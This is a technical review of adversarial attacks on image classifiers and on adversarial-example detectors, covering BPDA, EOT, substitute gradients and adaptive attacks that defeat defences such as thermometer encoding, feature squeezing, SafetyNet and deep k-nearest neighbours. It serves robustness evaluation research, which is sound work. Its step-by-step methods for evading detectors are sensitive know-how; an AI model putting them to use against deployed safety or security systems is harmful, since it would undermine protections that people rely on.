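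Much of the recent work on steepness concerns spiking networks, image classifiers whose units output 1 when an internal value passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the gradient has vanished at a distance v from the threshold as the share of the area under the slope curve between −v and v. The share is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far from it. For a perfect step, it is 1 everywhere except at the jump.

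They then set a separate steepness for each unit and each picture, equal to a constant divided by the unit's average distance from its threshold during the attack. For the arctangent substitute they use, keeping the average share below 0.87 gives a constant of about 3.1. A unit that stays about 0.5 from its threshold gets a steepness of about 6, and one that stays about 5 away gets 0.6. The full method lowers the steepness a little further when the distance varies a lot. The new substitute and a new version of PGD together raised attack success enough that Wang and colleagues concluded earlier tests had significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks.

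An attacker can also try several substitutes. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) uses the identity and triangular, exponential and rectangular slopes of various widths, and reports that the choice can change which pictures the attack succeeds on. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) counts the network as fooled on a picture if any attack in such a collection succeeds.

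### Substitutes for rounding

Rounding is the easiest case. The identity is a natural substitute because round(u) is never more than 0.5 from u and its staircase-shaped graph has an overall slope of 1. But coarse rounding can still erase small changes. Reducing a colour to 3 bits leaves eight levels, spaced 0.143 apart. With an L-infinity limit of 0.031, only values within 0.031 of a boundary between levels can change after rounding, which is about 43% of them if they are spread evenly. The identity also assigns a gradient to the rest, even though changing them within the limit has no effect after rounding.

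### Thermometer encoding

For thermometer encoding with ℓ levels, the real function and the substitute that Athalye and colleagues used are

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/ℓ, and 0 otherwise

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max(x − k/ℓ, 0), 1 )

For a brightness of 0.66, whose ten-level code is 1111110000, the substitute gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these values up reproduces the code. (The paper says to round down, which would give ten zeros.)

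The substitute has a slope of 1 for the six levels that 0.66 exceeds and 0 for the other four, so BPDA sums the loss's derivatives with respect to the first six entries to get the pixel's gradient. The seventh entry contributes nothing to the gradient until the pixel passes 0.7, but the gradient is still good enough for an attack that takes many steps over thousands of pixels.

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during training. They reported that this raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known attack from 50% to 79.16%. The table shows how the defence did against their attack and against BPDA with an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

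| Network | Accuracy under the defence's own attack | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| With adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50% in the same comparison, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. The original tests had contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, more than the attack with full access to the defended network did.

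### Transforming the input

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways to clean ImageNet pictures before classification:

- **Cropping and rescaling** averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each colour to 3 bits.
- **JPEG compression** saves the picture at quality 75 out of 100.
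- **Total variance minimization** keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits them.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of natural images, choosing each at random from the ten closest matches in a collection of a million.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, and that quilting would be hard even to approximate with a differentiable function. They considered a median filter weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it.

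The attackers knew the classifier but not that pictures were transformed before reaching it, which is the zero-knowledge case. Relative distortion is the L2 size of the change divided by the L2 size of the picture. At a relative distortion of 0.06, networks trained on transformed pictures classified between 31% and 48% of pictures correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack, depending on the transformation, compared with 65% to 70% without an attack.

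BPDA requires only that the cleaned picture resemble the original, so the attacker does not have to approximate the patch search or the seams between patches. Athalye and colleagues used the identity function on the backward pass for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, EOT for cropping, and both methods together for the two remaining transformations. At a relative distortion of 0.01, a sixth of the level above, every targeted attack succeeded and accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and colleagues used a different network from Guo and colleagues, but they had first reproduced the original results on it.

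The paper gives two figures for the root-mean-square change per pixel, 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the results table. The table's figure is consistent with a relative distortion of 0.01 for a picture of ordinary brightness. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the process.

### Averaging over random choices

Against a random defence, EOT looks for a picture that works on average over the random choices. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients:

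∇ₓ E[ L(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x)) ]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side at each step by drawing a few transformations and averaging their gradients. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3 for half of the transformations and −1 for the other half, so the true average is 1. A single draw has the wrong sign half the time, but the average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to make adversarial examples that survive changes of viewpoint and lighting. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then rotated, shifted, rescaled, lightened or darkened them at random and added noise. On average, the classifier assigned the attacker's target class to 96.4% of the random versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. The classifier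 labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photos taken from different viewpoints, and a turtle in two.

Drawing new transformations at every step matters. The defence by Xie and colleagues resizes a picture to between 299 and 330 pixels across and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. When its designers attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, the defence kept an accuracy of 32.8%. They thought that attacking many more would be computationally impossible. EOT samples combinations instead of going through them all, and it reduced accuracy to 0% with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. According to Athalye and colleagues, the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

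If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, each draw goes through the real transformation on the forward pass and its substitute on the backward pass. With the identity as the substitute and n draws, the gradient becomes

(1/n) · Σⱼ ∇f evaluated at tⱼ(x), for j from 1 to n

An attacker can also use exact gradients for the transformations that have them and BPDA for the others, as one attack in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) does. The paper also describes training a neural network to imitate a transformation and using that network as the substitute.

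### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), including thermometer encoding and the input transformations. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the table gives the accuracy that remained under their attacks for six of these. The seventh, a detector based on neighbour distances, failed even against an attack not designed to evade it.

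| Defence | Pictures | Distortion limit | Method | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2, per pixel) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | BPDA | 9% |
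| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2, per pixel) | BPDA | 55% |

Stochastic activation pruning switches off units at random, and is most likely to switch off those with small outputs. Its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. Fixing a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, then averaging the gradient over ten random runs at each step, was enough to defeat it.

PixelDefend moves each image towards a nearby one to which a model of natural images assigns a higher probability. The PixelDefend paper reported an accuracy of 46% and dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoids both problems because its backward pass skips the cleaning process.

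Defense-GAN replaces each picture with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The attack failed against the real version, because its imperfect search for a replacement alters even those pictures. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

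The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

### When a substitute gradient lowers the loss

Moving against a gradient that is not the true one can still lower a loss. Let G be the true gradient, g the substitute gradient and η the step size. If G changes by at most M per unit of distance, a step against g changes the loss by at most

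−η (g · G) + ½ M η² ‖g‖²

The loss falls if the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart (g · G > 0) and the step size η is below 2(g · G) / (M‖g‖²). Near a minimum, G shrinks towards zero. The search can settle there if g shrinks too, but if g keeps its size, the upper limit on η also falls towards zero, and a search with a fixed step size moves away again.

Yin and colleagues proved when these conditions hold for training a small network with one layer of threshold units, which output 0 or 1. A threshold has no useful gradient for any single input, but the loss averaged over all inputs changes smoothly with the weights, because a small change in the weights alters the output for only a small share of inputs. They compared the gradient of this averaged loss with the average substitute gradient for normally distributed inputs.

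For all three substitutes they studied, g · G is never negative. With the slope of ReLU or clipped ReLU (ReLU capped at 1), the averaged loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough, and training converges. With the identity, the average substitute gradient is generally nonzero at certain local minima, so the loss can rise after training approaches one of them.

Experiments on larger networks gave similar results. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 whose units had 4-bit outputs, clipped ReLU gave an accuracy of 91.2%, ReLU 86.6% and the identity 54.2%. When Yin and colleagues continued training from the two better solutions with the identity, the training loss rose even with a very small step size. On a small MNIST network, the three accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

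The proof does not cover attacks on detectors. It concerns weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes one input. With no average over many inputs to smooth the threshold, G is zero wherever it exists. That makes g · G zero too, so the condition cannot hold. The proof also assumes a squared loss, normally distributed inputs and two layers of weights, but a detector may have many layers, count features or compare neighbours.

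Adding noise to a threshold partly justifies using a sigmoid's slope in the backward pass, because that slope is the exact gradient of the noisy threshold's average output. With several thresholds in succession, the gradient is only approximate. An attacker doesn't need a guarantee that the approximation will work, because they can run the finished picture through the real classifier and detector to check whether it fools both.

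## Attacks on detectors with non-differentiable parts

An attacker can use BPDA in a detector penalty so that the penalty has a gradient even where the detector rounds or filters the picture. This worked against feature squeezing, a detector that researchers had already evaded with cruder methods. It worked much less well against a later detector that counts attack steps, but a simple search that doesn't use the detector's gradient did evade that detector.

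### Feature squeezing

A squeezer is a transformation that removes detail from a picture. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, classify each picture both before and after squeezing, and reject it if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. They use three squeezers:

- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each brightness value to fewer levels, which erases small changes to many pixels.
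- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels.
- **Non-local means** averages each small patch with similar patches elsewhere in the picture.

If p(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for picture x, and gᵢ is one of the squeezers, the detector's score is

S(x) = maxᵢ ‖p(x) − p(gᵢ(x))‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The score runs from 0 to 2. If squeezing changes the probabilities of cat and truck from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.2. If it changes them from 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.7.

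He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), attacked this detector before BPDA existed. To get past bit-depth reduction, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and computed the gradient without the rounding. After each step they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier still misclassified it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the least distortion. For median smoothing, they added the filter to the network, since a median passes a gradient to the pixel with the median value.

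He and colleagues then attacked a detector that combined the two squeezers. The search weighted the gradients for the original and smoothed pictures equally. The rounded picture contributed no gradient but still counted towards the score, and they kept only pictures that scored below 0.3076. The attack succeeded on every picture. The table gives the mean L2 distortion.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
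|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Bit-depth reduction, to 1 bit (MNIST) or 3 bits (CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so the detector rated them as less suspicious than natural pictures.

Oddly, the combined detector took less distortion to evade on CIFAR-10 than bit-depth reduction alone. A picture passes the combined detector if its score is below 0.3076, which means that rounding changes one class's lead over another by no more than that. Such a picture still fools the classifier after rounding, unless the wrong class had only a small lead. The search against rounding alone therefore probably missed closer adversarial examples, so its distortion of 0.945 probably overstates the protection that rounding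 gives.

Leaving out the rounding works because the classifier's gradient at the original picture is often similar to its gradient at the rounded one. BPDA with the identity is a more careful method because it computes the gradient at the rounded picture. The difference matters most on MNIST, where rounding to one bit turns a brightness of 0.4 into 0.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked the classifier alone, without a detector penalty or a gradient through the squeezers. They raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. In untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST, raising κ from 10 to 40 increased the success rate against classifier and detector together from 0% to 87%, and the mean distortion from 1.96 to 3.59. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 10 to 50 increased the success rate from 32% to 96%, and the mean distortion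 from 0.27 to 1.42.

High confidence helps here, as it does against Feinman's dropout detector, because probabilities barely change while the lead stays large. If there are two classes and squeezing lowers the "truck" logit by 5, a lead that falls from 10 to 5 gives a score of about 0.01, and one that falls from 1 to −4 gives about 1.4. An attacker who knows nothing about the squeezers can therefore evade the detector just by requiring higher confidence.

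### Feature squeezing under BPDA

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, added a term for each squeezer to the attacker's loss:

−log pₜ(x′) + Σᵢ ‖p(x′) − p(gᵢ(x′))‖₁

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the target class t becomes more probable. The sum is the detector penalty. The detector uses the largest of the three differences, but a small sum guarantees that the largest is small, and the sum gives a gradient for all three squeezers at once. BPDA approximates the gradients of bit-depth reduction and non-local means.

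If the identity replaced a squeezer on both passes, the squeezer's term would become ‖p(x′) − p(x′)‖₁, which is always zero. BPDA uses the identity only on the backward pass, so the classifier's gradients are taken at x′ and at gᵢ(x′). These gradients generally differ, so they don't cancel.

On ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 20%, feature squeezing caught 0.3% of these attacks when they used the cross-entropy loss and none when they used the margin loss. On CIFAR-10, it caught 7.4% and 9.6%, respectively. All four rates are below the false positive rate, so the detector again flagged altered images less often than natural ones.

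BPDA accounts for only part of the attack's success. At a false positive rate of 10%, adding the penalty to the cross-entropy attack on ImageNet reduced detection from 67.2% to 0.2%. With the margin loss, detection was only 2.0% even when the attack ignored the detector. This fits Sharma and Chen's finding, because the margin loss can produce very confident mistakes and the limit of 0.1 is large enough to allow them.

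### A detector that counts attack steps

Yu and colleagues tested feature squeezing for comparison with a detector of their own. The paper's subtitle, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, refers to its main idea: almost every natural picture has adversarial examples nearby, so their presence can serve as evidence that a picture is genuine. The detector makes three measurements:

- **Robustness to noise.** It adds Gaussian noise ε to the picture and computes ‖p(x) − p(x + ε)‖₁. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.
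- **Steps towards a chosen class.** It runs a gradient attack on the picture and counts the steps until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class, up to 200 on ImageNet.
- **Steps away from the current class.** It counts the steps until the classifier outputs any other class, up to 1,000.

The detector rejects the picture if any of the three numbers is above its threshold. A natural picture usually keeps its label under random noise, but a few well-aimed steps can change the label. An adversarial example just across the boundary between two classes fails the noise test. If the attacker moves the example further past the boundary, it withstands noise, but the detector then needs more steps to change its label.

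Yu and colleagues argued that the two demands conflict, and built an adaptive attack to test this. Its loss has four terms:

L = λ·L_fool + L_noise + L_towards + L_away

**L_fool** makes the classifier output the target class. It is the cross-entropy between p(x′) and the original picture's class probabilities, with the values for the true class and the target class swapped. If the classifier gave the original 0.9 for cat and 0.02 for truck, the attacker aims for 0.02 for cat and 0.9 for truck. This avoids an unnaturally confident answer, which noise would disturb more. **L_noise** is the noise measurement, averaged over random draws.

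The other two terms replace the step counts. Write Jᵢ(x) = −log pᵢ(x) for the loss on class i. Then

L_towards = the average of Jᵢ( x′ − α∇Jᵢ(x′) ) over the classes i other than t

L_away = −Jₜ( x′ + α∇Jₜ(x′) )

L_towards takes one step of size α towards another class and measures how far the classifier still is from choosing that class. L_away takes one step away from the target class and rewards a drop in the classifier's confidence in that class.

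The one-step losses change gradually, unlike the step counts. L_towards falls if one step towards "dog" raises the probability of "dog" more than before, even when the step count stays the same. If L_towards falls low enough, a single step changes the label, and the count is 1.

The replacement loss, L_towards, is stricter than the detector. An image that needs several steps to cross the decision boundary can still pass the detector, but L_towards keeps pushing it closer to the boundary, where it is less robust to noise. This makes the tests seem to conflict more than they do.

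### The derivative that BPDA leaves out

The one-step losses contain a gradient, so differentiating them exactly requires second derivatives. Take one class, drop the subscript and call the stepped picture

s(x) = x − α∇J(x)

Its derivative with respect to x is I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. H describes how the gradient changes as the picture changes. The chain rule gives

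exact gradient of J(s(x)) = (I − αH) · ∇J(s(x))

BPDA with the identity as the substitute treats s(x) as if its derivative were I, which leaves

BPDA gradient of J(s(x)) = ∇J(s(x))

The forward pass still takes the real step, so the classifier's gradient is evaluated at the correct point, s(x). BPDA drops the term −αH · ∇J(s(x)). For L_away the step has the opposite sign, so the derivative is I + αH.

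The size of the error depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the gradient. If J(x) = kx²/2, the curvature is k, and the exact gradient is 1 − αk times the BPDA gradient. With α = 0.005, this factor is 0.9 at a curvature of 20, so the error is small, but it is −0.5 at a curvature of 300, so the BPDA gradient has the wrong sign. In general, a small step against the BPDA gradient lowers the one-step loss if the curvature along that gradient is below 1/α, which is 200 in this example.

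In a ReLU network, the logits are piecewise linear functions of the input image, so all the curvature comes from softmax, except where the linear pieces meet. The softmax curvature is close to zero when one class has almost all the probability, and larger when several classes have substantial probability. BPDA is therefore most accurate where the classifier is confident, and less accurate near the decision boundary that the attacker is trying to approach.

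The result would be different if the step used the sign of the gradient, as PGD with an L-infinity limit normally does. The derivative of x − α · sign(∇J(x)) is exactly the identity matrix I wherever no entry of the gradient is zero, because the derivative of sign is zero there. BPDA would then compute the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation.

Yu and colleagues' formulas use the raw gradient, not its sign. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the published code and found that neither the attack nor the part of the detector that counts steps takes the sign. Yu and colleagues told them this was intentional. So BPDA does ignore H in this attack. Its role is also unusual, because the one-step losses have an exact gradient almost everywhere, and the approximation only reduces the computation needed.

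Yu and colleagues measured the saving. The attack took 14 seconds per image with BPDA and 31 seconds with full differentiation.

### How the detector did in its own tests

The table gives the detection rates on ImageNet for the cross-entropy attack with BPDA, at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Each column has a false positive rate of 20%. The learning rate sets the size of the attacker's steps.

| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps towards a class alone | Full detector |
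|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

A faster search produced images that got past the noise test more often but took more steps to undo. The full detector's lowest detection rate, including against attacks with the margin loss, was 49%. The full detector sometimes does worse than the better of its two tests alone, because combining them requires more lenient thresholds to keep the false positive rate at 20%. On CIFAR-10, where natural pictures tolerate much less noise, the lowest detection rate was 37.4%.

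Full differentiation did not make the attack stronger overall. The lowest detection rate on ImageNet was 53.6%, slightly higher than with BPDA. One of the six attacks did improve, with its detection rate falling from 68.8% to 58.7%. The missing second derivatives were therefore not the main reason the attack failed so often.

The one-step terms contributed little in any form. At a false positive rate of 10%, the lowest detection rate was 26.4% with all four terms and 30.4% with only L_fool and L_noise. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that their attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack, but it could equally mean that the two one-step terms were ineffective.

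They also tried the boundary attack, which uses only the system's decisions, and it made little progress against the full detector. This seemed to rule out the possibility that the detector was only obstructing gradients. They concluded that the detector made the system harder for any attacker to evade, though they did not call it impervious.

### A search along a line

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one search could minimise four terms at once, particularly when only L_fool had an adjustable weight. They expected L_fool to dominate and the other terms to have little effect on the final image.

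A gap in the results also looked suspicious. With a limit of 0.1, the cross-entropy attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and the margin-loss attack over 32%, although the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. (The two rates match the original paper's figures for an attacker unaware of the detector, so the four-term loss cannot have caused the gap.)

They traced the gap to the attack not taking the sign of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident and as large as 1 when two classes are nearly tied. Without the sign, the step length varies just as much. The gradient of the margin loss usually stays within a factor of ten.

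The detector has the same weakness. It estimates the distance to another class by counting steps, but the count also depends on the size of the gradient. On ImageNet, each step of its search away from the current class changes the image by 0.2 times the gradient. If no entry of the gradient exceeds 0.00001, even 1,000 steps move each pixel by at most 0.002, although the search allows changes of up to 0.03. A high count may therefore mean only that the classifier is confident. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better if it had used the sign of the gradient.

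Their own attack has no detector penalty. It starts with 100 ordinary PGD steps against the classifier, which produce a confident adversarial example x_adv. It then tries pictures on the straight line between the original and this example:

x_a = a · x_adv + (1 − a) · x

The picture is the original at a = 0 and the confident adversarial example at a = 1. A picture between the two is often far enough across the boundary to withstand noise, yet close enough for the detector to change its label in few steps. The attack uses binary search to look for such a picture. The table uses invented thresholds of 0.5 for the noise measurement and 10 for the step count, and every picture in it fools the classifier.

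| a | Change under noise | Steps needed | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 (fails) | 1 (passes) | away from the original |
| 0.75 | 0.1 (passes) | 25 (fails) | towards the original |
| 0.625 | 0.4 (passes) | 8 (passes) | stop |

The paper's text swaps the two updates, but its explanation describes these moves. If a picture fails both tests, the attack generates a new confident example and starts again. The attacker must also check the label at each point, because the original picture normally passes both tests.

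Tramèr and colleagues had first tried 1,000 evenly spaced values of a. This search took several minutes per picture because the detector runs its own attack each time, and the search sometimes missed a solution that a finer one would have found.

With the binary search, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. Both attacks stayed within the distortion limits of the original evaluation. Some images satisfy both of the detector's tests, even though, as Yu and colleagues had said, satisfying one makes it harder to satisfy the other.

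Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA is not a general tool for minimising arbitrary non-differentiable functions, and that a loss must be designed for it and already be "almost differentiable". The advice is sound, but this case only partly supports it. Exact gradients of the same four-term loss did no better, so the problem was mainly the loss and the way the attack searched. The evidence better supports their other conclusion, that combining several terms produces a loss that is hard to optimise.

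### SafetyNet's quantised activations

Some detectors have thresholds inside the network. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) convert each ReLU output in one of the classifier's later layers to a code for the range it falls in. With one threshold per ReLU the code is 0 or 1, and with three it has four possible values. They expected adversarial examples to produce unusual combinations of codes.

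A support vector machine, a simple trained classifier, then compares the whole code c with codes cᵢ from training:

f(c) = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ · exp( −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + b

Here yᵢ is 1 if training example i was natural and −1 if it was adversarial, and the weights aᵢ and the constant b come from training. The detector is harder to attack because the codes have a derivative of zero almost everywhere and the exponential is nearly flat unless c is close to one of the cᵢ. If two binary codes differ in 20 places, the exponential is about 0.00005 when σ is 1 and 0.33 when σ is 3.

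Lu and colleagues attacked their own detector by replacing its thresholds with sigmoids and increasing σ. This is smoothing rather than BPDA, because the search uses the altered detector on the forward pass too. They acknowledge that smoothing can badly misrepresent the real detector, and suggest that their attacks failed because a detector smooth enough to search was too different from the real one. BPDA avoids part of this trade-off by keeping the real codes on the forward pass, but it doesn't make the exponential less flat.

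On CIFAR-10, their most successful attack on the detector fooled both models 22% of the time. Against a detector like Metzen and colleagues', which has ordinary gradients, it succeeded 96% of the time. The highest rate on ImageNet was 45%.

SafetyNet also rejects a picture if the second-highest probability is more than a quarter of the highest on CIFAR-10, or more than half on ImageNet. Attacks that evaded the codes tended to leave the classifier with low confidence, so this rule cut the highest success rates to about 10% and 23%. It also rejected 7% of natural pictures on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet.

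*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) later evaded a version of SafetyNet without using its gradients. Lu and colleagues had not published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the detector for MNIST, with four codes per ReLU. They added random noise to the pictures they wanted to attack and recorded the classifier's logits and the detector's probabilities for the noisy copies. They then trained ordinary networks to reproduce these outputs from the raw pixels.

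The attack followed the gradients of the imitations and checked each candidate against the real system, where it had to fool the classifier, satisfy the confidence rule and pass the detector. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 images, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.37. It did not require knowing which layer the detector uses or what its thresholds are. The test covered only a rebuilt detector on MNIST, so it does not show how much distortion would be needed to evade the original on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

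### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours replaces the classifier's final decision with a vote. At each layer of the network, it finds the k training pictures whose outputs are closest to the new picture's and counts their labels. It also computes a credibility score by comparing the number of dissenting neighbours with the numbers seen for a separate set of natural pictures. Low credibility suggests an adversarial example, so the system can be used as a detector by setting a threshold on the score.

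A training picture has a vote if its distance is at most η, the distance to the k-th neighbour, and no vote otherwise. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this threshold with a sigmoid of steepness 4 and minimised

Σᵢ Σ_l wᵢ · σ( ‖f_l(xᵢ) − f_l(x′)‖ − η_l )

where f_l(x) is the output of layer l for picture x. The weight wᵢ is 1 if training picture xᵢ belongs to the class the attacker wants and −1 if it belongs to the original class. The sigmoid is close to 0 when xᵢ is well within the threshold distance and close to 1 when it is well outside. Minimising the sum therefore brings in neighbours from the wanted class.

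The choice of neighbours can trap a search among the pictures that are closest at the start, so Sitawarin and Wagner chose in advance the 75 training pictures from the wanted class that were closest to the original in the first layer. They also fixed each η_l at the average distance to the k-th neighbour, which avoids a new neighbour search at every step. As in Lu and colleagues' attack, the sigmoid replaces the threshold on both passes, but success is judged by running the final picture through the real system.

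On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%. Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack, which makes the input's first-layer output resemble that of a single picture from another class, left accuracy at 88.91%. Its objective does not improve when the input gains other neighbours from the wrong class.

The attack was less effective against the credibility score than against the classification. A threshold of 0.1 let through 28% of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at a limit of 0.3. It also reduced accuracy on natural digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. But the attack had no term for credibility, so these figures do not measure what an attacker could achieve by targeting it. A version of the attack with a mean L2 distortion of about 3.4 raised average credibility to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for natural pictures, and reduced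 accuracy to 0.6%.

*AdvKnn* (2019) extends the smoothing by replacing the neighbour search with a differentiable block that estimates the distribution of the nearest neighbours. An attacker can add this block to existing gradient attacks.

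## When the approximate gradient fails

A substitute gradient is useful only if a step against it usually lowers the attacker's real loss. Tramèr and colleagues consider BPDA suitable for "almost differentiable" functions but don't define the term. A simple case suggests a meaning. Suppose a detector score has ten flat stretches between x = 0 and x = 1, with heights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The score has no useful gradient, but it rises with x overall, so the identity function's gradient gives the right direction everywhere. If the same ten heights came in random order, that gradient would be right only about half the time. A smooth curve through the shuffled heights would match the score more closely, but an attacker who followed it would only reach the nearest dip.

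### Neighbours that change during the search

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a picture. Ma and colleagues used it to tell adversarial examples from natural pictures:

LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ / r_k ) ), for i from 1 to k

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of natural pictures, measured in one of the classifier's layers. The LID is about 1.4 if the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 if they are at 3, 3.5 and 4. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples from existing attacks had a much higher LID than natural pictures, and trained a simple classifier on the LID values from all the layers.

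Athalye and colleagues also tried to evade this classifier by adding an LID penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. The attack had a 0% success rate, even with no limit on distortion. According to them, the search got stuck because the gradient depended only on the current neighbours. It ended at images that either didn't fool the classifier or didn't get past the detector. LID has an ordinary gradient as long as the neighbours stay the same, so this failure did not involve BPDA. A BPDA substitute that keeps the neighbours fixed on the backward pass would have the same problem.

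Athalye and colleagues dropped the penalty and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, with an L-infinity limit of 0.015. These examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Gradients that hold only on a tiny plateau

The k-winners-take-all defence replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer computes 5.1, 5.0 and 2, the next layer receives 5.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture then changes the first two values to 5.0 and 5.1, the next layer receives 0, 5.1 and 0, which is a very different input. The gradient reflects how the current winner's value would change, but not that another unit is about to replace it.

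When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near natural images, it jumped repeatedly between flat stretches, even though they changed the images by at most 0.1%. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

They then estimated the slope over a much larger region. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same as the distortion limit. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version of the defence, and from the claimed 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version. The new function had therefore made adversarial training less effective.

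The text of the paper describes this as a finite-difference estimate, which can be written as

ĝ = (1/M) · Σⱼ [ L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ) ] / (2σ²) · δⱼ

for M random changes δⱼ with standard deviation σ. The formula printed in the paper instead averages gradients at the altered pictures. The difference matters for a function with jumps: the average gradient of a threshold is still zero, but comparing two values of the loss picks up any jump between them.

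The two inputs have to be far enough apart, as with the staircase function. The invented detector that counts three features gives 2 at both x = 0.785 and x = 0.795, so the estimated slope is 0. At x = 0.59 and x = 0.99 the counts are 1 and 3, so the estimated slope is 2 / 0.4 = 5, and the attacker learns that reducing x should help.

### A poor match and a random mask

ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, discards a random fraction of an image's pixels and fills them in by matrix estimation. Its designers tested it using BPDA with the identity as the approximation. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps and an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and accuracy fell to 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced it to 15%. For an adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training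 achieves alone.

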